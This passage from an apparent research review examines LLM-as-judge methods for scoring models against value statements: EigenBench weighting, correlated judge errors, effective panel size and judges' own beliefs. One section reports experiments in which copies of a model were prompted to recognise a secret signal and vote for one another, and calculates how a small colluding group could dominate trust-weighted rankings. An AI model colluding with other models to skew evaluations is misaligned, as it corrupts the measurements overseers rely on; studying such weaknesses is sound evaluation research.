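| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 6.88 | 1439 | 6.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1489 | 6.50 | 1505 | 6.60 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 7.00 | 1529 | 6.67 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 6.25 | 1516 | 6.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 6.50 | 1514 | 6.10 |

The kindness scores span 116 points. On conservatism, six of the eight models are within 24 points of one another, so their order means little. The deep ecology scores have wider margins of error because few Reddit questions touch on the subject and judges often declared ties.

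An earlier version of the paper reported that self-ratings on conservatism reversed the judged ranking. The ICLR version no longer shows this reversal, and Grok 4 comes first in both rankings. The two rankings are nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of about −0.16 for conservatism and 0.41 for kindness, though eight models are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero. Claude 4 Sonnet shows the largest mismatch. It gave itself the lowest rating on both statements, but the judges placed it third on kindness and second on conservatism. The survey and the judged answers measure different things, but this alone doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

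The ICLR version also compares the model judges with seven people, some of whom wrote the paper, who judged answers under the kindness statement. Chang and colleagues measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in the trust they gave each model. The reported average distance was 0.313 both between two people and between a person and a model, but the average for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros, two people were about 0.37 apart on average, so the models were somewhat closer to the people than the people were to one another.

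In another experiment, Chang and colleagues ran five of the models with no persona and with four personas (utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate), each set by a few sentences of instructions. All 25 combinations answered and judged under the kindness statement. The choice of language model accounted for 21% of the variance in trust scores and the persona for the other 79%, although the 79% includes any tendency of a persona to work better on one model than on another. The large effect of prompting is one more reason to compare a tuned model with a prompted version of its starting model.

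### What moves the scores

The choice of questions can change a model's rank. Chang and colleagues scored five models on kindness with three sets of questions. Grok 4 scored 1468 on the Reddit questions, 1493 on dilemmas written for AI systems and 1559 on opening messages that volunteers had sent to chatbots. It ranked fourth on the Reddit questions and second on the opening messages. The 91-point difference between those scores is nearly as large as the gap between first and fourth place on the Reddit questions. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 1530 on the Reddit questions but 1460 on the opening messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all three sets.

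The wording of the value statement mattered less. Each of the five models wrote a statement of conservatism from ten principles by the American writer Russell Kirk, and Chang and colleagues ran the whole test with each version. The models did not benefit from having written the statement. No model's score had a standard deviation above 16 points across the versions, though 16 points is large given that six models' scores fall within a 24-point range.

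A model's score also depends on which other models are in the population. In a population of four, Grok 4 led GPT-4.1 on kindness by 1501 to 1482. After two Claude models joined, GPT-4.1 led by 1487 to 1478, even though Chang and colleagues had rescaled the scores to keep the average of the original four fixed. Without such rescaling, Elo scores from different populations are not comparable, because 1500 always means an average share of the trust within a population. ValueArena (2026), a public leaderboard built on EigenBench, addresses this by including the same three reference models in every run and setting their average to 1500.

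### Models that favour a secret word

The judges are also contestants, so models that recognise one another by a signal in the text could vote for their own side. Chang and colleagues told the "plebeian" copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to do this. Biologists call similar behaviour the greenbeard effect, after a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one.

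Up to five of these colluding copies joined three other personas of the same model (neutral, corporate and Taoist). The colluders' scores rose, but those of the three original personas barely changed, even when the colluders were in the majority. This is only limited evidence that the scores resist collusion, because Chang and colleagues had fixed the average of the three original personas' scores, so the test could only show whether those scores moved relative to one another. The colluders also sometimes failed to vote for their own side, and Chang and colleagues expect that a colluding majority would dominate if given a more forceful prompt.

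Weighting by trust can make collusion worse. Suppose two colluders join three honest models. The honest judges give the colluders 30% of their trust, less than the even share of 40%, and the colluders keep 95% of theirs within the pair. If all five judges count equally, the colluders get 56% of the trust. Under EigenBench's weighting, they get 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. The number of colluders doesn't appear in that formula, so a small group that trusts almost nobody else can take over the ranking.

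ValueArena reduces this effect by mixing a fixed amount of equal weighting into every round. If that amount were 15%, the colluders' share in the example would fall to about 70%.

A tester could produce a mild form of such a scheme by accident by entering five checkpoints from the same training run. The checkpoints may share a distinctive vocabulary and tend to choose answers that use it.

### Is a model that fits the values a better judge of them?

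The weighting rests on the premise that a model whose behaviour fits the value statement better is also better at judging whether other models fit it. The argument is that writing a kind answer takes an understanding of what kindness requires, which also helps in recognising a kind answer by someone else. Chang and colleagues say in a footnote that this probably holds for kindness, but that plainspoken models may be no better than others at judging plain speech.

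*Notes on EigenBench*, a reader's commentary, objects that having a trait is different from being able to recognise it. An excessively compliant model might overrate the compliance of others, while a sophisticated model without the trait could spot it easily. In the repair example, likewise, a starting model that always recommends a new washing machine can probably still tell which of two answers puts repair first.

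The premise that models better at a task are also better at judging it has good support on questions with right answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared how accurately Llama, Gemma and Qwen models solved tasks with how accurately they judged solutions. The correlation was 0.71 on general knowledge, 0.80 on mathematics and 0.90 on programming. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found a similar pattern but cautions that this may only be because stronger models are better at most things.

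Values are a harder case because a model can identify what a value requires without acting on it. The nearest evidence comes from *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), which compared models' accuracy as judges of safety with their general ability and the safety of their own behaviour. Neither consistently predicted which models judged well, and the best judge in one language was not always the best in another.

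Chang and colleagues tested EigenBench on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged one another's choices without seeing the correct answers. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as their true accuracy. This is good evidence that models can rank one another on science questions, but it barely tests the weighting. The most trusted model had only 1.6 times the weight of the least trusted, so equal weights would probably have produced almost the same ranking. On kindness, the highest weight among the eight models was about twice the lowest.

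A misreading shared by many models is a more serious worry. Suppose two of three models mistake fond descriptions of old objects for a commitment to repair. Both write such descriptions, and as judges each assigns 45% of its trust to itself, 45% to the other, and 10% to the third model, which gives plain advice on repairs. The third model assigns itself 50% and each of the others 25%. If all three judges counted equally, the third model would receive 23% of the trust. EigenBench gives it 17%, because the two models that misread the statement gain influence by rating each other highly.

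Models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Nobody seems to have measured this for fit to a value statement, where there is no answer key to check the judges against. ValueArena lists as a known limitation that its weighting cannot correct an error shared by all its judges.

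### Estimating reliability from the verdicts alone

Xu and colleagues weight judges without looking at the judges' own answers. Their judge-aware ranking adds one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k × (s_i − s_j)))

In this version the strengths s can be negative and are the same for all judges. Judge k's discrimination, γ_k, measures how sharply the judge responds to a difference in strength. In one panel, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had a γ of 3.5 and a version of DeepSeek R1 distilled into Llama 70B had a γ of 0.05. If one model's strength is 1 higher than another's, the Kimi judge prefers the stronger model 97% of the time and the DeepSeek judge prefers it 51% of the time. The method estimates the strengths and the γ values together, and verdicts from a judge with a low γ hardly affect the ranking.

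EigenBench reduces to the same formula as judge-aware ranking if its lists contain a single number and judges never declare ties. Judge-aware ranking assumes that all judges read the question the same way and that some are noisier than others, while EigenBench's longer lists also allow for different readings. A single scale is probably too simple for a value statement.

Xu and colleagues tested their method on general quality, using a prompt about helpfulness, accuracy and similar criteria. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, the method's ranking of 20 models correlated at 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all ten judges counted equally. They also note that weighting the judges moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where most people would have expected it. But GPT-4's estimated strength was 0.728 and the runner-up's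 was 0.725, with margins of error of about 0.2, so the two were effectively tied.

Another experiment mixed six weak judges with two strong ones. Weighting the judges, rather than counting them equally, raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the weighted method itself produced the reference ranking from the full data, so the comparison favors that method.

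In their simulations, collecting more verdicts did not correct a wrong assumption about the judges. When judges differed in discrimination and the analysis ignored this, the confidence intervals became less reliable as the data grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate.

γ measures how decisively a judge follows the ranking that the panel as a whole supports, and Xu and colleagues state that it is "not a measure of objective correctness". If most of the panel mistakes solemn prose for conviction, a judge that ignores the prose will look noisy and lose weight. Their model also assumes that judges' errors are independent once the strengths and γ values are known, so it cannot represent a bias that several judges share. It is as vulnerable to a shared misreading as EigenBench, but it removes one route to influence because the judges need not be contestants.

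### Entering a tuned model and its starting model

Chang and colleagues used EigenBench to score Llama 3.1 8B and the version that Maiya and colleagues had trained on their "loving" constitution, which also served as the value statement. The rest of the population was three other small models and the original Llama 3.1 8B with the constitution in its prompt.

| Model | Elo | Share of trust |
|---|---|---|
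| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 1579 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 1573 | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1468 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1447 | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 1434 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, starting model | 1426 | 11% |

The tuned model received 2.3 times as much trust as its starting model. If all the judges had agreed and none had declared ties, that ratio would correspond to a win rate of 70%. Training clearly moved the answers towards the constitution, and the prompt moved them about as far. Many of the criteria concern tone, such as speaking gently and conveying warmth, so the score measures manner more than beliefs.

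Another problem is that the prompted and tuned models make up a third of the judges but hold just over half of the trust, as calculated from the published Elo scores. Both kinds of model had been steered towards the constitution, and both may prefer answers in their own style. A tester can check how much this matters by recalculating the scores using only the other judges' rows. Chang and colleagues also describe a variant in which people serve only as judges and hold a fixed share of the trust, and the same arrangement would work for outside models.

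Judge-aware ranking is useful only when the panel compares more than two models. If the panel compares only the tuned model with its starting model, each judge's γ restates how often that judge chose the tuned model. In closestfriend's 2026 test of Brie Llama 3B, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the tuned model 75.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 56.1%. The formula would rate Haiku about 4.6 times as discriminating as Gemini only because Haiku chose the tuned model more often.

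Adding the prompted model, the model tuned on neutral text and an unrelated chat model makes five contestants and ten pairs. The estimate of a judge's γ then also draws on comparisons that don't involve the tuned model. With 57 questions, four judges and both answer orders, ten pairs take 4,560 verdicts, compared with 456 for one pair. A smaller number of verdicts calls for fewer judges, since Xu and colleagues found that spreading a small number of comparisons over many judges could make the ranking worse.

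## How many independent opinions a panel holds

On questions with known answers, panels of language models hold far fewer independent opinions than they have judges, because the judges often make the same mistakes.

### Why more judges should help

The usual argument for panels goes back to the first jury theorem, which Condorcet proved in 1785. It applies to a group that votes by majority on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his two conditions as competence and independence. Each voter must be right more than half the time, and one voter's mistake must not make another's more likely. If both conditions hold, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty.

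If each judge is right 70% of the time and the judges' errors are independent, a majority of three judges is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of nine 90%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

Real voters rarely meet the second condition, independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and prove a weaker theorem, in which large groups still do better than small ones but remain fallible. Language models may well violate independence too, because their developers train them on similar text with similar methods.

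### Nine judges from seven families

The most direct measurement is in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli tested them on 1,000 items from each of three sets of questions about short texts. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

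Kohli then simulated how accurate a majority vote would have been if the same judges had made their errors independently. The simulation kept each judge's pattern of mistakes and allowed for some items being harder than others. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is known.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
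|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Majority vote, actual | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |

On the three sets of text questions, the panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than it would have been if the judges' errors were independent. The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is well within chance. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

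Question difficulty explains little of this. Controlling for three levels of difficulty, measured by how much the human labels disagreed, accounted for only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall, and controlling for ten levels accounted for 13.5%. The prompt does not explain much either. Rewording it, reversing the order of the labels or making the judges' output more random left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, their errors became more alike and the effective number fell to 1.94.

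### Working out the effective number

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the actual panel's. It depends on φ (phi), the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same questions. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30 of 100 questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 9. If they are both wrong on about 17, φ is close to 0.39.

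The average of k independent errors, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/k. If every pair of judges has the same correlation φ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ. Dividing the number of judges by that factor gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between Kohli's judges on MNLI was 0.391. For nine judges, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent opinions. Four judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.391), or 1.84, so the other five add only about a third of an independent opinion. At this correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent opinions.

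Newer models have not raised this limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement on the same three sources of questions with 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The effective numbers were 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00, slightly lower than for Kohli's nine judges. The effective number on MNLI implies an average correlation of about 0.49.

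One reason may be that better models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Replacing every judge with a stronger one may therefore make a panel more accurate but leave it with fewer independent opinions.

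### The comparison with people

Kohli estimated the same number for people by drawing ten of the human labels for each item. Ten people were equivalent to 5.79 independent judges on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, about twice the figures for the nine models. The extra person makes little difference to the comparison.

The comparison also favours the people because their own majority defined the correct answers. If most people misread a sentence, their misreading becomes the correct label and isn't counted as a shared error, as it would be if most of the models misread it. People are probably still more varied than this panel, but the twofold gap may overstate the difference.

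### Better ways of combining the votes

Kohli tested whether three more sophisticated methods could extract more information from the judges' votes than a simple majority does. One of them, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone and weights the votes accordingly. It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. The AlphaNLI gain closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, the best result for any method that Kohli considered stable.

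A second method weighted judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers. It gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. The third also used known answers, and gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped with those of others. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but scored 2.5 points lower than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

The weighting schemes in EigenBench and judge-aware ranking, which cannot correct a shared misreading either, are unlikely to do much better.

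### Better than the average judge, but rarely the best

Kohli's results seem to contradict *Replacing Judges with Juries*, in which a panel of three small models agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did. Kohli's explanation is that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, whereas the harder test is the best one. That isn't quite right, since they published figures for each member as well, but those figures largely support the point:

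| Agreement with people (kappa) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three members | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat its average member by 0.02 to 0.03 on all three sets of questions. It beat its best member by only 0.014 and 0.004 on two of them and did worse than that member on the third. In Kohli's own data, the majority vote of nine judges also beat the average judge, with 72.0% accuracy on MNLI compared with 67.5%.

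Results from other tasks are mostly similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median score of three or four judges with the score of the most accurate single judge on seven sets of graded answers, and the median was not clearly better on any set.

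*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) is one exception. It used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported statements such as "colour: silver". Those 21 judges had an effective number of only about 2.6, yet their majority was more accurate than any one of them. The researchers had accepted 89% of the final labels without review because the majority agreed with them, which somewhat favoured the majority in this comparison. But even a little independence can help when the judges are about equally good.

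To choose the best judge instead of using a panel, testers need questions with known answers, which they rarely have for fit to a value statement. Without them, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a bad judge by accident, but that doesn't justify treating its verdict as much more accurate than that of one good judge.

### Consistency and debate

Panels can also make verdicts more consistent. Feng and colleagues measured how often single models and two panels of three models changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The stronger panel did so on 6.7% of easy pairs, compared with 7.2% for its best member, and the weaker panel on 11.6%, compared with 13.3%. On hard pairs, where one model had written all the answers, the improvement was only 2 to 4%. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy.

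Letting judges debate mostly made their verdicts less consistent. Feng and colleagues used ChatEval, a system in which copies of one model take roles such as critic and scientist and discuss the answers before voting. With a small Qwen model, inconsistency on easy pairs rose from 12.9% to 33.4%. With a larger model, it rose from 18.0% to 26.1% on easy pairs but fell from 64.9% to 51.8% on hard ones. Changing the number of rounds, the roles or the order of speaking did not bring it below the level without debate.

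Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points when a weak judge debated a strong one. They caution against crediting the debate, because their script replaced unreadable verdicts with a default and did not record how often. The gains could also mean that the weak judge deferred to the strong one. For a worldview test, separate verdicts have the further advantage of showing the tester where the judges disagree.

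### When there is no correct verdict

All of these effective numbers depend on knowing which verdicts are errors, but a worldview test may have no correct verdict. Suppose the value statement is "Keep things in use", and the question is what to do with an empty town hall. One answer is to restore it as a museum, and the other is to convert it into flats. The first keeps more of the building and the second gets more use out of it, so careful readers could disagree about which fits the statement better.

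If a tester asks 100 people and treats the majority's choice as correct, as Kohli did, a judge can be marked wrong for a defensible answer, such as one that 40 of the 100 chose. This problem affects Kohli's data, where an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer on the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the low effective number, which was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

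Li and colleagues compared the panel's split with the human split, so they didn't have to choose one correct label. If 60% of people choose one label and 40% the other, a perfect panel would also split 60/40. They then calculated how many randomly drawn human labels would match the human split as closely as the 32 judges did. The number was 2.3 for MNLI, 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for AlphaNLI. For a different panel of 32 judges and 1,000 online comments that people had rated as toxic or not, it was 1.5. Toxicity is the closest of these tasks to a question of values, so the panel's 32 votes may be a particularly poor guide to how people would split on such questions.

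The tester can calculate the correlation between verdicts without human labels. In closestfriend's test of a very small Qwen model, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite agreed on 53 of 57 prompts. If there were no ties, the correlation between their verdicts was 0.81, and the formula gives an effective number of 1.1.

That figure is useful for the margin of error. The two judges' 114 verdicts determine the win rate about as precisely as 63 independent verdicts would, barely more than the 57 from one judge. The clustered standard error makes essentially the same correction. The figure doesn't show that the judges share a bias, because two judges would agree on every prompt whether they were both perfect or both always chose the longer answer.

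Disagreement is more informative. If each pair has one correct verdict and two judges disagree on 20% of the pairs, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Agreement sets no such limit in the other direction, because judges that never disagree could be wrong about everything. (A panel can also agree with itself much more than it agrees with people.)

Low correlation isn't always a good sign either. Judges that choose at random have an effective number equal to the size of the panel, but they fail Condorcet's first condition.

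To measure shared errors directly, the tester needs pairs for which people clearly agree on the better fit. In some of these pairs, one answer should fit better in voice and the other in stance, as in the rewritten washing-machine answers described earlier. In Kohli's data the effective number stabilized only with about 200 to 300 items, so a few dozen such pairs would give only a rough estimate.

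### What a unanimous vote is worth

If nine independent judges, each about as accurate as Kohli's, all gave the same answer, they would be wrong about once in 5,000 cases. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI items but wrong on 9.1% of them. Their unanimous answers were still more reliable than their split ones, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one judge disagreed.

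Unanimous labels had a much better record in the product-description test than on MNLI. Scarinci and colleagues had an expert check 100 labels on which all 21 judges agreed, and the expert overturned none. With only 100 checks, the true error rate could still be nearly 4%. The expert overturned 12 of 300 labels with a split vote. Whether a description mentions the colour silver is a far clearer question than whether one sentence implies another, and fit to a worldview seems closer to the second.

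Unanimous errors are also hard to notice. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, gave three small open models factual claims in which a number or a name had been changed to make the claim false. Depending on the type of change, all three accepted the same false claim 3 to 18 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. A procedure that asks a person to review only the cases where judges disagree will miss all of these errors. The unanimous errors disappeared when the judges could check the claims against a trusted source, but in a worldview test the judges already have the value statement, and there is usually nothing further to give them.

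A unanimous vote for the repair model's answer is better evidence than a vote of three to one, but it may only mean that all four judges favor the model's writing style. Any sample of verdicts that people review should include unanimous ones.

### Choosing judges that differ

Asking one judge several times adds very little. Yang and colleagues found that errors in repeated verdicts from the same model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges on one benchmark. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Changing the prompt helps less than changing the model. In the product-description test, three models from different families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

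However, choosing judges from different developers doesn't guarantee independent opinions. In Kohli's MNLI test, the average error correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, which makes the two judges worth 1.25 independent ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of 0.16 and were worth 1.72. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of independent judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Family preference is still a reason to include several developers, even where their models make similar errors.

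Picking the most accurate judges is not the best method either. Li and colleagues tested every possible panel of five or seven judges from a pool of 32, on all four sets of questions. In each case, some panels were more accurate than the panel of top judges and also more varied in their errors. Swapping at most two members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of error variety by 25 to 56%. The swaps replaced judges ranked between 1st and 6th for accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The gains may be smaller in practice, because Li and colleagues chose and evaluated the panels on the same items. A tester who copies the method should choose the panel on one set of labelled pairs and check it on another.

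Three to five judges with measurably different errors are probably enough for a worldview test. In Kohli's data, three judges were equivalent to 1.69 independent judges on average, five to 1.96, and all nine to 2.18. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), which tested juries on grading summaries and sourced answers, found that performance peaked with five to eight judges and then levelled off or fell.

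## Judges' own beliefs

Judges that make different mistakes can still hold the same opinions about the subject of a test. If most of a panel regards repair as the responsible choice, it may prefer the repair model's answers for that reason, whatever the value statement says. A worldview that the judges share then scores too high, and one that they reject scores too low. ("Belief" here means only that training has made a model favour one claim or position over its opposite.)

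Suppose a judge follows the value statement in 80% of pairs and picks the tuned model's answer in 75% of those. In the other 20%, it picks the answer it agrees with. The tuned model's win rate is then 80% (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2) if the judge always agrees with it and 60% (0.8 × 0.75) if the judge always disagrees, even though the tuning worked equally well in both cases.

### Rating a claim and its negation

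The most direct evidence comes from *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of short arguments from 1 to 7. Some were single sentences without evidence, each paired with its opposite. In one example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" got a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" got a 6, with praise for its "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus". Human raters gave both sentences a 1 because neither contains an argument.

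For harmful claims, such as stereotypes about social groups, the gap between the two versions ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3 4B to 2.56 for Aya Expanse 8B. DeepSeek v3.2, a much larger model than either, had a gap of 2.51, so size alone does not eliminate the gap. Tulu 3 8B had the largest gap, about 3.4 points out of a possible 6, on misinformation.

Zahraei and colleagues also read the reasons models gave for rating bare claims highly. In 88% of these cases, the model acknowledged that the claim lacked support but still gave it a high score, for example because it was a "generally accepted truth". In most of the other cases, the model appealed to a vague scientific consensus that the claim had not mentioned.

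The effect persisted for harmful claims and misinformation under four versions of the prompt, including one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. Telling the judge to set its own views aside made the gap larger in 35 to 43% of conditions.

Tulu 3's developers released a version from each stage of training, which helps in tracing the source. Its gap on misinformation was 2.44 points after training to imitate example answers, 3.29 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 3.14 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Training on preferred answers is common among chat models, so judges from different developers may well have acquired similar tendencies.

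### Essays, debates and documents

The same bias appeared in three other tasks, which used 200 claims and seven models. In one task, the models graded well-written essays with the same structure but opposite conclusions. Gemma 2 9B scored essays supporting a harmful claim 3.40 points lower than essays opposing it. The gap was 2.76 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.24 for Llama 3.1 8B.

In another test, two debaters gave speeches with identical structures on opposite sides of a claim. Gemma scored the debater on the true side 2.22 points higher than the opponent, and OLMo 3 7B scored that debater 0.36 points higher. When the researchers asked OLMo to reason explicitly, its gap rose to 2.86 points. Reasoning before a verdict may therefore increase this bias, although reflecting on each answer separately reduced position bias in *EigenBench*.

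The third task is the closest to a worldview test. The models had to check a false claim against a document that supported it. Gemma followed its own belief over the document 90% of the time, GPT-4o Mini 39% and OLMo 19%. A value statement has the same role as that document, since the judge is supposed to apply it whether or not the judge agrees with it.

### A person who does not exist

A judge might rate true claims as more persuasive because truth is a good reason to be persuaded. Zahraei and colleagues separated learned belief from accuracy by inventing a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, so that no judge could be right or wrong about him. They trained one copy of OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents praising Anvik and another on 836 documents criticising him.

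After training on the praise, the rating of "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and the rating of strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. After training on the criticism, the rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. These are the most striking examples, but the average changes were between 1.0 and 1.7 points. The training was unusually intensive, with 40 passes over the praise and up to 500 over the criticism.

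Even so, the experiment shows that fine-tuning can change how a model judges arguments as well as what it says. This matters when the tuned model is also a judge, as it can be in *EigenBench*. A model trained to favour repair may give higher ratings to any response that recommends repair.

### From persuasiveness to fit

We cannot infer from these results how large the bias would be in a worldview test. Most of the judges were small or old by current standards, and the main experiment used ratings of single texts rather than paired choices. Most of the claims with large gaps were matters of fact, or stereotypes that developers train models to reject. Even the Anvik experiment taught the model supposed facts about a person. A judge may have a much weaker preference about whether to repair a washing machine.

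In the study, GPT-4o Mini refused to say whether atheists or Jews were more moral. But when it rated how persuasive bare sentences were, it gave "Atheists are moral" a 5, "Muslims are moral" a 3 and "Jews are moral" a 2. A judge with these preferences could easily favour a secular worldview over a religious one.

A study of debates on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions gives some reason to doubt that judges always prefer the side they agree with. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded which side each of four models favoured on 145 questions. The models won more debates when they defended that side, perhaps partly because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured it too.

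In a study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5-chat compared two arguments by the same debater model on the same question. It rated the argument against the debater's own position higher, especially for clarity and relevance. The study did not measure GPT-5-chat's own views, but if it shared the debaters' opinions, as seems plausible, it rated arguments it disagreed with higher.

### Taking sides as a judge

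A tester probably can't avoid biased judges by asking each candidate for its opinion and keeping the ones that stay neutral. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Five models first answered the questions, with a neutral answer allowed. Each then judged pairs of short texts that argued for opposite sides, and could declare a tie.

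The models were far less neutral as judges. The share of neutral verdicts was 79 to 96 percentage points lower than the share of neutral answers on controversial questions, and 34 to 69 points lower on moral dilemmas. Results were more mixed when the models scored each text separately. On moral dilemmas, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave equal scores more often than it had given neutral answers.

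Judges may declare few ties for reasons other than favouring a position. Their instructions asked about helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and one text may have been better written. Judges also rarely declare ties when comparing pairs on other criteria, as Tripathi and colleagues found with formatting. In another test, which used debates, the share of ties depended almost entirely on the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared ties in 8 to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62 to 65%, whichever models were debating.

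Radharapu and colleagues did, however, find some pattern in the sides that judges took. The judges often chose to save more lives in moral dilemmas, answered "no" to unsettled scientific questions and favoured vegetarianism. A model that answers "it depends on the machine" when asked about repair may likewise repeatedly pick the same side when comparing two answers. Testers should therefore examine candidates' verdicts rather than their stated opinions.

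### Where judges place the centre

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three models as judges, chosen for their different political leanings. In the researchers' early experiments, Grok 4.1 had been the model furthest to the right and GPT-4.1 Mini the one furthest to the left, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. Eight models played through 20 scenarios on subjects such as the minimum wage, and the judges scored their answers on ten traits, including egalitarianism and respect for tradition. A weighted sum of the trait scores placed each answer between −100 (right) and +100 (left).

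The three judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91. They also scored three control answers. The clearly left-leaning answer averaged +50.1, the clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. All three judges could tell the positions apart, but they scored the balanced answer as left of centre. Claude's average score as a contestant was +24.8, which is well to the left of zero but only about 9 points from the balanced answer.

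The scoring formula could explain much of that displacement. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one, and a balanced answer normally shows a lot of nuance and little certainty. On the raw scale from 0 to 20, a score of 18 for nuance adds 7 points and a score of 6 for certainty adds another 4. Those two traits alone would put the answer at +11 before the judges had considered any political position.

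There are also too few controls to show that judges treat the two sides differently. Only one answer leaned right, and it may have scored further from zero because it was more extreme. A better check would use several answers for each position and have people confirm that they are equally strong.

### Asking for fit instead of merit

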